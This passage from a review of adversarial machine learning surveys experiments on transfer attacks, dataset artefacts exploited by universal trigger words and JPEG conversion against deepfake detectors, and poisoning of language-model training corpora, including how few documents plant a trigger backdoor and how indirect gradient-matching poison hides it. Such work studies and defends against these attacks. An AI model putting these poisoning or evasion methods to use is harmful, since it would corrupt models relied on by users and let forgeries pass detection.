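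| Data set | Shared data | Shared classes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.43 | 0.66 |

On the two data sets with 100 classes, CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, attacks clearly tended to do better as the attacker and victim shared more data. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the tendency was weak. On CIFAR-10 it was reversed, and the attacker did better with none of the victim's data than with all of it. Richards and colleagues had no explanation for this.

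A correlation measures how consistently two things rise together, but not how far. Suppose an attack lowers the victim's accuracy by 30 percentage points with no shared data, and by 31, 32, 33 and 34 points as the overlap rises to 100 percent. The correlation would be 1, although the theft gained the attacker only four points. The high figures in the table are therefore evidence that sharing data helps the attacker, but they don't show how much.

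When the models had few classes in common, results varied widely between runs. One likely reason is that an attack on a surrogate produces whichever wrong answer is easiest. It may make the surrogate mistake one breed of dog for another, which is useless if the victim doesn't distinguish between the two breeds. Richards and colleagues therefore developed a masked attack, which doesn't depend on any one wrong answer being available. At each step, it hides a random selection of the surrogate's classes, calculates the alteration, and averages the results over 100 such selections.

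With the masked attack, the number of shared classes hardly mattered on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, but success rose steadily with the amount of shared data. This is the best evidence that stealing the victim's own examples helps an attacker. Even with no overlap, both models learned from the same collection, so the attacker already had a sample from the same population as the victim's data. The strong version of the fragile features theory, under which any such sample would work equally well, therefore cannot be quite right.

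The experiment favored the attacker by assuming a correct guess of the victim's architecture and by allowing an ε of 0.3. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, each value could change by almost a third of the range, which anyone looking at the picture would notice. Changes that large may do considerable damage even when made using a poor surrogate, so the gain from shared data could differ for inconspicuous attacks.

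### Data from a different source

An outsider who cannot get the victim's data often has to collect material elsewhere. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, reproduced this situation with pictures from two search engines, Bing and Google. They trained 72 models on three tasks: telling bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. The models differed in the three things DUMB stands for: the source of their data, their architecture, and the balance between the two classes, which ranged from equal numbers to one in five. They then ran 12,960 tests with 13 methods of altering a picture.

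Architecture made the clearest difference. Attacks developed on a surrogate worked much better when the victim had the same architecture, and were nearly useless against many victims with a different one. The task also mattered. Attacks transferred poorly between models that distinguished bikes from motorbikes, a task the models performed almost perfectly, and well between models that distinguished men from women, the hardest task for the models. On that harder task, the one method designed for transfer fooled the victim nearly every time in four of the eight combinations of matching and mismatched conditions.

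The effect of the source is less certain. Alecci and colleagues measured it by comparing attacks from Bing-trained surrogates on Google-trained victims with attacks in the opposite direction. The results were nearly the same for cats and dogs and differed somewhat for men and women. But in both directions the surrogate and victim were trained on data from different sources, so the comparison cannot show how much using the same source would have helped the attacker. They also reported a statistically significant difference for cats and dogs, which is puzzling because those results were nearly the same.

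A mismatch in class balance could reduce success considerably. Pictures from the rarer class were easier to disguise than those from the common one. An attacker with a stolen data set would know which class is rare in it, although the victim may have rebalanced the data before training.

Alecci and colleagues also tried simple alterations that need no surrogate, such as blurring the picture or covering part of it with a black square. These beat gradient-based methods in about a quarter of their comparisons, mostly when the surrogate and the victim had different architectures. An attacker who steals the data set but trains a surrogate with the wrong architecture may therefore do no better than one who uses these simple alterations.

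The follow-up, *DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025), used about 130,000 tests to examine victims that had undergone adversarial training, which mixes altered pictures with correct labels into the training set. In telling men from women, this defence helped much less when the attacker's pictures came from the other search engine. The pattern was weaker on the other two tasks. In about a fifth of the tests, adversarial training made the victim easier to fool, although most of these attacks had been weak to begin with.

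The detailed results allow a fairer comparison of data sources than the 2023 study did. Marchiori and colleagues divided the gradient-based tests equally between surrogates trained on data from the victim's source and surrogates trained on data from the other source. The source made almost no difference, since about 52 percent of the cases in which the defence backfired involved the same source and 48 percent a different one. Architecture mattered more, as surrogates with a different architecture from the victim's were used in two thirds of the tests but in 81 percent of the failures. These figures describe when a defence fails, not how often the attack succeeds.

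Bing and Google are also rather similar sources, since both index the public web, and the two collections may contain some of the same pictures. The motion-sensor data sets of Sah and Ghasemzadeh differ much more, because different teams recorded them with different devices on different parts of the body. When the surrogate and the victim were trained on the same data but used different algorithms, one standard attack succeeded between 52 and 90 percent of the time. When the surrogate was trained on data from smartphones worn at the waist and the victim on data from sensors on the chest, wrist and ankle, no attack of the same strength succeeded more than 13 percent of the time. With alterations nearly twice as large, the best attack succeeded 40 percent of the time.

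Another pair of data sets gave success rates of up to 82 percent, so having the wrong data may not always reduce success that much. The figures also do not isolate the effect of the data, because the models differed. The tests with shared data mostly used simpler models that worked from summary statistics, while the tests across data sets used neural networks that took the raw signal as input.

### Newer results, and a misleading label

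Some of the highest success rates come from attacks on programs that detect deepfakes, which are fake images or videos of people made with AI. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, trained five detectors of different designs on one data set, FaceForensics++. They limited each change to 9/255 of the brightness range, about 3.5 percent, so that viewers would not notice it. An attack called projected gradient descent succeeded 99.6 percent of the time against the detector used to develop the alteration, and 89.8 percent of the time against the other four. Two other attacks succeeded between 56 and 60 percent of the time against the other four.

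This is close to the situation Comiter described, in which the attacker has the data but doesn't know the system's design. It shows that a shared data set can expose several different systems to one inconspicuous attack.

Serrano and colleagues also report success rates of 65 to 67 percent when they ran the same attack "cross-dataset", and conclude that an attacker does not need access to the defender's data distribution. Their experiment does not support this conclusion, because the surrogates and the victims were all trained on FaceForensics++ and only the attacked images came from another collection. To test an attack without the victim's data, they would have had to train the surrogates on a different data set.

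Transfer rates between models can still be low. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tested eight models used to read ballots and found a transfer rate of only 0.6 percent for one pair, though no pair had a rate of zero. However, the paper counts every mistake on an altered ballot as transfer, which could include mistakes the victim model would have made anyway.

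Attackers can also improve a surrogate without better data. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 image models and found that alterations transferred better to other models when they were developed on models that had undergone adversarial training, a technique for defending against attacks, than when they were developed on ordinary ones.

### How much the copy is worth

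No experiment gives a general figure for how much an attacker gains from having the victim's data. A good experiment would use the same architectures and the same small ε throughout, and train one surrogate on the victim's data, another on a separate sample from the same source, and a third on data from elsewhere. Richards and colleagues compared the first two kinds of surrogate and found a gain on their larger data sets, but mostly reported it as correlations. For everyday pictures, the gain is probably moderate, and smaller than the gain from knowing the victim's architecture.

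The thief can also learn from a copy which classes the victim is likely to recognise and how common each one is. This may matter more than the pictures, because an attacker who can make only one attempt needs to know beforehand whether it is likely to work. In the experiments that varied the overlap, the results became much more predictable as the models shared more classes.

Stolen data should be most valuable where the attacker has no good substitute. Anyone can download pictures of cats, so experiments with such pictures probably understate what an enemy would gain from classified radar or infrared images. Comiter's argument is strongest for such military data. The poor transfer between some of the motion-sensor data sets supports the same conclusion, but only weakly because of the mixture of models.

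Language models, by contrast, are trained partly on Common Crawl, which attackers don't need to steal because they can download it as easily as developers can. The experiments above all used classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers, so their success rates may not apply to models that write text.

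## Experiments on exploiting how a data set was made

The people who build a data set decide where to look for material, what to ask of the workers they hire and how to save the files. These decisions leave artefacts in the data, which an attacker may be able to exploit without a stolen copy or a surrogate.

### Telling data sets apart

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros trained classifiers to identify which of twelve object-recognition data sets a picture came from, using 1,000 pictures from each. The best classifier was right 39 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for guessing. Some of the data sets were meant to show city streets and others single objects, which could explain much of this result. So Torralba and Efros repeated the test with only cars, cropped from the pictures in five of the data sets. The classifier was still right 61 percent of the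 time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The cars differed between data sets. Caltech-101 mostly showed them from the side, for example, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

Models trained on one collection also did badly on the others. At finding pictures that contain a car, their average score fell from 53.4 out of 100 on the collection they were trained on to 27.5 on the others.

*A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the experiment with much larger collections. YFCC holds 100 million photographs from Flickr, CC holds 12 million captioned pictures from around the web, and DataComp holds a billion from Common Crawl. After training on a million pictures from each, a neural network correctly named the source of new pictures 84.7 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. Twenty machine learning researchers averaged 45.4 percent, although they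 could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked.

Liu and He also checked whether the network was only detecting traces of file compression. Shrinking every picture to 32 by 32 pixels should destroy most such traces, but accuracy was still 68.4 percent. As a control, they split YFCC at random into three pretend data sets. The network could memorise a small number of these pictures, but on new ones it did no better than guessing. The differences it found between the actual data sets were therefore real.

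Liu and He tried all 20 ways of choosing three collections out of six, and the accuracy exceeded 80 percent in 16 of them. The exceptions were the four combinations that included both DataComp and LAION, the two collections drawn from Common Crawl. Models trained on these two collections may therefore share more weaknesses than one would expect from the collections' different names.

*What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) reports that researchers have also applied the test to brain scans and licence plates. A model with the same ability could recognise a benchmark. But a data set can be recognisable without being vulnerable. A collection with many pictures of mountains is easy to identify, but an attacker can't exploit the mountains unless they tend to appear with a particular label. Liu and He also concede that the concrete form of most of the differences remains unclear, and an attacker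 can't imitate them without knowing what they are.

### Guessing the answer from half the question

Language inference is the best-documented case of artefacts that correlate with particular labels. The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair according to whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves the matter open (neutral).

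The standard data set for this task, Stanford's SNLI, has more than half a million pairs. Its makers showed online workers the caption of a photograph and asked them to write one hypothesis of each type. In the example given in the instructions, the caption was "Two dogs are running through a field" and the entailed sentence was "There are animals outdoors". The neutral sentence described some puppies running to catch a stick, and the contradiction described the pets sitting on a couch.

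*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) describes the workers' habits. To write an entailed sentence, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". For a neutral sentence, they added an adjective or a purpose. For a contradiction, they used a word like "nobody" or "no", or wrote that the person in the caption was asleep. Gururangan and colleagues think the example in the instructions influenced the workers, because some of these habits match it closely. The word "cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs.

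Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone to measure how well these habits predict the correct label. Nobody can tell whether "There are animals outdoors" follows from a caption without seeing the caption, so the classifier should have been right about a third of the time, but it was right 67 percent of the time. On MultiNLI, a later data set with premises from sources including fiction, letters and telephone calls, it was right about 53 percent of the time.

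In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran the same kind of test on ten data sets. On six of them, their model clearly beat always guessing the most common label. It gained most on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two data sets for which people had invented the hypotheses. Artefacts also appeared in data made by other methods. For one data set, a program had replaced words with supposed paraphrases. Bad replacements often made the sentence ungrammatical, so bad grammar suggested that the answer was "not entailed".

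Some clues of this kind are ordinary knowledge of the world rather than artefacts, and they would hold in any data set. On another data set, for example, the model of Poliak and colleagues correctly guessed that experts were sentient and that a campaign was not.

Models that read both sentences also benefited from the habits. Gururangan and colleagues called a test question easy if their classifier had answered it correctly from the hypothesis alone, and hard otherwise. The best of three such models answered 93.4 percent of the easy SNLI questions correctly but only 72.7 percent of the hard ones. Its overall score of 86.5 percent therefore overstated its skill, though it still did far better than guessing on the hard questions.

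### One word that defeats several models

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for single words that, placed in front of any hypothesis, would make a model fail. They searched using the gradients of two models and held out a third to test transfer. All three were trained on SNLI. Putting "nobody" in front of the hypothesis cut each model's accuracy on entailed hypotheses from about 90 percent to 0.5 percent or less.

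Suppose a test contains 10,000 entailed pairs, including the one about the dogs. The Decomposable Attention model would label about 8,946 of them correctly. The attacker then puts "nobody" in front of every hypothesis, which turns the example into "nobody There are animals outdoors". The model now labels 15 pairs correctly and 9,943 as contradictions.

The word works because of the workers' habits. Gururangan and colleagues had measured how strongly a word *w* goes with a class *c* by its pointwise mutual information (PMI):

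PMI(w, c) = log [ p(w, c) / (p(w) · p(c)) ]

Here p(w, c) is the share of all sentences that contain the word and belong to the class, p(w) is the share that contain the word, and p(c) is the share that belong to the class. If a word is equally common in sentences inside and outside the class, the fraction is 1 and the PMI is 0.

Take 900 sentences, 300 from each class, of which 50 contain "sleeping". If 44 of those 50 are contradictions, the fraction is (44/900) / (50/900 × 300/900) = 2.64, and its natural logarithm is 0.97. These made-up numbers match the 88 percent of uses of "sleeping" that Poliak and colleagues found in contradictions. They also found "Nobody" 52 times, always in a contradiction, which gives the highest value possible when a third of the sentences are contradictions, log 3 or about 1.10. (Gururangan and colleagues also added 100 to every count, so that rare words would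 not dominate the ranking.)

Wallace and colleagues ranked the words in SNLI by the same measure, and "nobody" was highest for contradiction. They then skipped the gradient search and tried other words with a high PMI. The table gives the results for the Decomposable Attention model.

| Word added | How the word was chosen | Entailed sentences labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| none | | 89.46% |
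| championship | gradient search | 0.06% |
| nobody | gradient search | 0.15% |
| tv | PMI | 1.45% |
| no | PMI | 2.26% |
| naked | PMI | 3.77% |

The words chosen by counting did almost as well as those from the search. Gururangan and colleagues had mentioned "tv", "no" and "naked" as signs of contradiction a year earlier, so a reader of their paper could have carried out this attack without SNLI or any model. Adding "no" or "nobody" can change what a sentence means, so the label "contradiction" may not be entirely wrong in those cases, but this hardly applies to "tv".

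Even on SNLI, the attack did not reliably make models misclassify contradictions. The most damaging word only reduced the Decomposable Attention model's accuracy on contradictions from 84.8 to 63.8 percent. Wallace and colleagues suspect the models recognise entailment mainly by the words the two sentences share, and no fixed word can increase this overlap for every premise.

Knowing the artefacts also helped much less on SQuAD, a data set where a model must find the answer to a question in a paragraph. Wallace and colleagues added text to the paragraph to make one model answer "new york" to every "where" question. Adding only the words "new york" succeeded 16.9 percent of the time. Surrounding them with words that often appear next to such answers in SQuAD raised this to 19.9 percent, while surrounding them with words from a gradient search, which requires a model to work on, raised it to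 46.7 percent.

The same was true of OpenAI's GPT-2, the one text generator they attacked. A nonsense string found using the smallest version made that version produce explicitly racist text 63 percent of the time and the next larger version 58 percent of the time. The string did not match any known habit of the people who wrote GPT-2's training text.

The inference models in these language experiments were small networks that had learned the task from a single crowd-written data set. Current general-purpose models learn from vastly more text, so adding one word is unlikely to reduce their accuracy to almost zero. A company that trains a small classifier on one crowd-written data set still runs this risk. For current systems, there is better evidence on artefacts in pictures.

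### Detectors that learned the file format

Developers train detectors to tell AI-made pictures from photographs using collections that contain both. GenImage, one of the largest, takes its photographs from ImageNet, which stores them as JPEG files. Its fakes come from eight image generators, and GenImage stores them as PNG files. JPEG saves space by discarding fine detail, which leaves faint traces in the picture, whereas PNG discards nothing. The sizes differ too, because each generator makes square pictures of one fixed size, while the photographs vary in size. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) lists six collections with a similar difference in format.

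Grommelt and colleagues suspected that detectors were learning the images' file format. When they converted GenImage's fakes to JPEG at quality 95 out of 100, the detectors classified far more of them as photographs. A detector trained on fakes from BigGAN, an older generator, classified every one as a photograph.

To check whether compression had simply erased the generators' traces, Grommelt and colleagues ran a control with real photographs stored without compression, which contain no such traces. A detector trained on fakes from the generator Midjourney classified 80 percent of these photographs as real. After light compression it classified 95 percent as real, and after heavy compression all of them. The detector had learned to treat compression itself as a sign of a real photograph.

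A forger can exploit this just by saving the fake as a JPEG file. Social networks often compress pictures automatically, so some forgers will have carried out the attack without knowing it.

Grommelt and colleagues then removed the difference by training new detectors on photographs saved at JPEG quality 96 and on fakes compressed to match. On test pictures compressed at quality 95, average accuracy rose from 53.9 to 67.2 percent. When they also matched the sizes, average accuracy across the eight generators rose from 71.7 to 82.7 percent for one type of network and from 74.1 to 85.8 percent for another. Accuracy improved this much even though the matching left them with less than a quarter of the original training pictures.

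Accuracy fell by about seven points on Wukong, a generator whose pictures were the same size as the fakes used in training. The old detectors had probably relied partly on size there. Other artefacts remain in GenImage. Its photographs come from ImageNet, but some of the generators were trained on LAION, so a detector might learn the difference in style between the two collections. Some generators also put an invisible fingerprint in their output, and a detector that relies on it will fail on generators that don't.

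### Tests on newer pictures

A detector that relies on the artefacts of its training data set should do well on that data set and badly on others. *Scaling Up AI-Generated Image Detection with Generator-Aware Prototypes* (2025) reports this pattern in a detector called SAFE, which was more than 95 percent accurate on three benchmarks but about 50 percent accurate, no better than guessing, on three others.

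Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, tested 15 published detectors on pictures from 26 recent generators, mixed with an equal number of real ones. Accuracy ranged from 38.8 to 55.4 percent, and three detectors caught at most 0.2 percent of the fakes. Ding and colleagues had saved every picture as a JPEG, so one would expect such results from detectors that treat compression as a sign of a photograph. But they did not test the effect of the format separately, and they attribute the low accuracy to the age of the training data.

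*Where Detectors Fail* (2026) supports that explanation, arguing that training sets cover only a few generators and that detectors therefore learn the peculiarities of those few. Results for a detector called Effort also support it. Effort averaged 90.1 percent on GenImage, according to *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026), but only 47.6 percent in the test by Ding and colleagues. *SciFigDetect* (2026) tested it on scientific figures, where it accepted every real figure and missed every fake in two of three categories. After retraining on figures from Google's Nano Banana, Effort recognised 97.6 percent of that generator's fakes, but only 28.4 percent of those from a GPT model. Both sets of fakes belonged to the same collection, so a new generator can apparently defeat a detector even when the collection is put together in the same way.

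The two explanations suggest different attacks. If the detector relies on the file format, a forger can get any fake past it by converting the file. If it detects only fakes from old generators, the forger has to use a new generator, which may be even easier.

In *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), Yu, Zhang and colleagues collected 600 fakes that had circulated online, many with false claims about news events, and 638 real photographs of similar subjects. Ten specialised detectors scored between 50 and 67 percent in balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on fakes and the accuracy on photographs. The best two were B-Free and DDA, whose makers had carefully matched the real and fake training pictures. Matching seems to help, but B-Free still caught only 36 percent of the fakes. These pictures are also difficult for other reasons, since some are small edits to real photographs and others are screenshots.

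Thirty-seven percent of the fakes were labeled "real" by at least three quarters of the systems tested. A forger could therefore get past most detectors with one of these pictures. The systems had different designs and training data, so shared data are only one possible reason they failed on the same pictures.

Eight current general-purpose models did better than the specialised detectors, averaging 73 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 79 percent. General-purpose models can draw on knowledge of the event. For example, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign in flames partly because the sign had survived the fire.

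However, these models also use clues that a forger can easily remove. For 126 of the fakes, Yu and colleagues had both the original post and a version cropped to the picture. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol recognised 62 percent of these fakes in the original posts but only 34 percent after cropping, probably because cropping removed captions and watermarks that had helped it.

### Attempts to remove artefacts

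Size alone does not prevent these faults, though defenders can argue that they all come from careless data sets and that larger, cleaner ones would not have them. The collections that Liu and He used were thousands of times larger than some of those from 2011, and a network could still tell them apart. It got better at this when it was trained on more pictures.

More varied material made language inference data harder to exploit. Models given only the hypothesis scored 67 percent on SNLI and about 53 percent on the more varied MultiNLI, which is still well above the roughly 35 percent from always choosing the most common label.

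Deleting the suspicious examples can create new artefacts. In an example from Gururangan and colleagues, removing every contradiction that contains the word "no" leaves the word mostly in entailed and neutral sentences, so it becomes a sign that the answer is *not* contradiction. The easy examples also teach things a model ought to know, such as that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues therefore preferred to balance each artefact across the labels instead of deleting examples.

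Another remedy is to change how people write the examples. In adversarial data collection, writers try to fool a trained model, and the makers look for sentences that do. Writing habits that the model has already learned to exploit then no longer reveal the answer. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) reports that models given only the hypothesis did no better than guessing on ANLI, a collection made in this way. But those models had learned from other, fairly small data sets, so the result shows only that the habits in those sets don't help on ANLI. ANLI could well have habits of its own, because a collection made by fooling one model will contain many examples of whatever that model gets wrong.

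The same paper tried several new sets of instructions for writers. These reduced what a model could guess from the hypothesis, but possibly only because the data were worse overall.

Trying to remove compression differences from a set of pictures can introduce new ones. Researchers often compress training pictures at random so that a detector can't rely on compression. But Grommelt and colleagues point out that the photographs were already JPEG files, so they end up compressed twice and the fakes only once, which leaves different traces. Ding and colleagues may have the same problem, since they saved every picture as a JPEG and many of the real ones were probably JPEGs already. After retraining on their collection, the best detector was 88.5 percent accurate on that collection's test pictures but no more than 69.8 percent accurate on two other collections.

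A more thorough approach matches the content as well as the format. B-Free, introduced in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024), trains on fakes generated from real photographs, so that the real and fake images show the same things. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) avoids the problem by modeling only real pictures and looking for pictures that do not fit the model.

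The best recent results suggest that good training data can make a large difference. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) compares five detectors trained on one shared collection and tested on pictures from 33 generators. It measures how often a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen photograph. Guessing would score 50 percent. The averages ranged from 82 to 96 percent, and were still between 82 and 93 percent for the 14 newest generators. This measure is more lenient than accuracy because the detector doesn't have to set the right cutoff between real and fake. Since the five detectors share training data, a forger who discovers an artefact in it may be able to fool them all.

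## Experiments on how little poison a training corpus needs

Unlike the attackers in the last two sections, a poisoner changes the training data. Experiments published since 2025 suggest that the number of bad pages a poisoner needs hardly grows with the size of the corpus, at least for simple backdoors in fairly small language models. Earlier research on poisoning language models' training data assumed that a larger corpus would require more bad pages.

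### How a document plants a backdoor

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, which uses the large web corpora, the model learns to predict each token of a document from the tokens before it. For a document with tokens x₁, …, xₙ, the loss is

L = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Afterwards the developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests.

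A poisoned document might consist of an ordinary paragraph, a nonsense word that appears nowhere else on the web, and a long string of random tokens. Each time the training program reaches such a document, it adjusts the model's parameters to make random tokens more probable after the nonsense word. Ordinary documents don't contain the word, so they do little to reverse this change. After enough poisoned documents, the model writes gibberish whenever the word appears in its input and writes normally otherwise.

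Researchers measure the dose either as the poison's share of the corpus or as the number of poisoned documents. The table shows how much the two measures diverge as corpora grow, for documents of 1,680 tokens each.

| Size of corpus | Documents in a 0.1% share | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |
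| 10 trillion tokens | about 6 million | 0.000004% |

The largest corpora are the safest if a backdoor needs a fixed share of the training documents, because few attackers could place six million documents. If a fixed number is enough, a larger corpus only gives the attacker more places to hide the poisoned documents.

### The fixed-count result

Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and each was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that earlier research had found makes the best use of computing power. The largest models were thus trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. To separate the effect of model size from that of data, the team also trained the two smaller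 sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. For each of these eight combinations of size and data, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the corpus, and they ran each version three times with different random starts.

Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters from The Pile, a public text corpus, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. Security researchers call this kind of poisoning a denial-of-service attack because it makes the model useless to anyone whose input contains the trigger.

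Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity. A text with a perplexity of 50 is about as hard to predict as a series of picks from 50 equally likely tokens. They had each model continue 300 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity by more than 50, at which point the text looked noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The number needed is therefore between 100 and 250, and it was much the same for a model trained on 20 times more clean text.

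One possible reason is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean text. However, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when model size stayed the same. In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues started from a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger of three invented Latin words. They varied the poison's share of the new data from 0.1 to 5 percent. At every share, the attack reached about the same success rate once the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples.

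The number of poisoned examples needed can be much higher than 250. In one test, Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on batches made up entirely of poisoned examples, and the German backdoor became reliable after about four batches of 1,024, or roughly 4,000 examples. They found that poisoned examples work less well when concentrated in this way, and suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn a behaviour, however many examples contribute to each one.

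Fine-tuning took fewer examples. Souly and colleagues needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German in more than 80 percent of attempts, whether the whole data set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The number depended much more on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model. Raising the rate sixteenfold reduced the number needed from 90 to 20. In a formula fitted to the fine-tuning results, the number grows with log log *n*, where *n* is the size of the data set. If it were exactly proportional to log log *n*, using natural logarithms, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples would raise it by only 26 percent. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit their results about as well, so this one is not a reliable way to predict how many poisoned examples a corpus of trillions of tokens would need.

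A developer would probably not notice such a small dose. On eight standard benchmarks, the poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean one. Poison does lower a model's general quality, but this effect depends on the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on corpora with much larger shares of poison and measured Δ, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. It approximately followed a power law,

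Δ ≈ C · εᵃ,

where ε is the poison's share and C and a are numbers fitted to the results. With a = 1, for example, a corpus ten times as large would reduce the damage from a fixed number of documents to a tenth. The fitted exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and the length of training. If the law also holds for tiny shares, a fixed dose does less and less visible damage as corpora grow, while the backdoor stays as strong as before.

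### What later training removes

Developers train chatbots further after pretraining, and this later training may undo the effect of the poison. Souly and colleagues tested this on the German backdoor by fine-tuning the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. The attack success rate fell almost to zero on Pythia, and 100 such examples brought it below 30 percent on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They did not run this test on the gibberish backdoor, which is the basis of the 250-document figure.

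A year earlier, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) had tested four planted behaviours, including the gibberish, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from the Allen Institute's Dolma corpus, with poison making up 0.1 percent of the training data. They then fine-tuned the models on helpful and harmless answers, and used direct preference optimisation to train them further on pairs of answers in which one was marked as better.

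The gibberish survived both stages, and some models still produced it for every prompt with the trigger. A backdoor that makes a model repeat its prompt also survived, and an attacker could use it to steal confidential instructions. The third behaviour to survive was a preference for one product over another, or for a false statement such as that California is larger than Texas. Zhang and colleagues had planted this preference without a trigger, so it affected anyone who asked about the subject.

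The fourth backdoor, which was meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, did not survive. The trigger still changed the output, but mostly into incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models were too weak to learn the intended behaviour. Their criterion for survival was also lenient, since any measurable difference from an unpoisoned model counted.

They tested smaller and smaller amounts of poison only for the gibberish attack. The attack clearly survived at 0.001 percent of the corpus, or 1 million tokens, but its survival at 100,000 tokens was unclear. The 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues contained 420,000 tokens, which falls between those two amounts, so the studies roughly agree even though their poisoned documents looked different.

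Later training seems to remove a planted behaviour best when it contains examples that contradict that behaviour. English answers to German questions contradict switching to German, and refusals contradict complying with harmful requests. Ordinary fine-tuning data has no examples that contradict producing gibberish after a nonsense word. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a result that fits this pattern. Poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2 percent) planted a backdoor that worked more than 90 percent of the time, and clean preference training on harmless answers then deactivated it.

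The pattern has exceptions. Souly and colleagues cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors planted by fine-tuning survived safety training, particularly in larger models. A developer who has removed one backdoor also can't be sure that nothing remains. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing backdoors completely without harming the model's normal performance is still an unsolved problem.

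### Poison that never mentions the trigger

A developer who knew the trigger could find and delete the documents that contain it. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, found a way to teach a model a secret response to a secret prompt without putting either in the corpus, which they call indirect poisoning.

The method relies on the gradients used in training. Two quite different texts can have the same effect on a model if their gradients point the same way. Bouaziz and colleagues searched for text that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

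cos(∇θ L_secret, ∇θ L_poison)

L_secret is the loss on the secret response after the secret prompt, L_poison is the loss on the poisoned text, and θ is the model's parameters. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. For a model with two parameters, the gradients (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine of 1, and (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a cosine of 0. Training on poisoned text with a high cosine changes the model much as training on the secret would.

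Bouaziz and colleagues trained models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters on corpora in which less than 0.005 percent of the tokens were poison. They tested for the secret by checking whether each of its tokens was among the model's 20 most likely predictions. This happens by chance about once in 2,500 cases, because the vocabulary has 49,136 tokens. The probability that a model trained without the poison would do as well as the largest model was below 10⁻⁵⁵. This is overwhelming evidence that the secret had an effect, but a model does not always write a token that ranks in its top 20.

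The poison also worked on models of a different size from the one used to make it, and poison made with a larger model worked better on the smallest. However, all the models used the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Bouaziz and colleagues do not know whether the poison would work with a different tokenizer, and developers often use different ones. The poison was also easy to spot, because the poisoned passages were jumbles of unrelated words, and a standard quality filter classified all of them as low quality.

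Their benign purpose was to let the owner of a data set find out whether a developer had used it. The owner could plant a secret in the data and later give a suspect model the secret prompt. If the data set were shared, these secrets could also help fill in the map of exposed systems that Comiter wanted.

### False medical facts

Poison can also do harm without a trigger, by teaching false facts to every user's model. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated such an attack on The Pile. They attacked one group of medical terms and left another alone as a control. According to a 2025 summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, even a small amount of false information resulted in models that could endanger patients.

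The corrupted models could still do well on common benchmarks, according to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a review that describes what appears to be the same study. Alber and colleagues therefore developed an algorithm that checks a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships.

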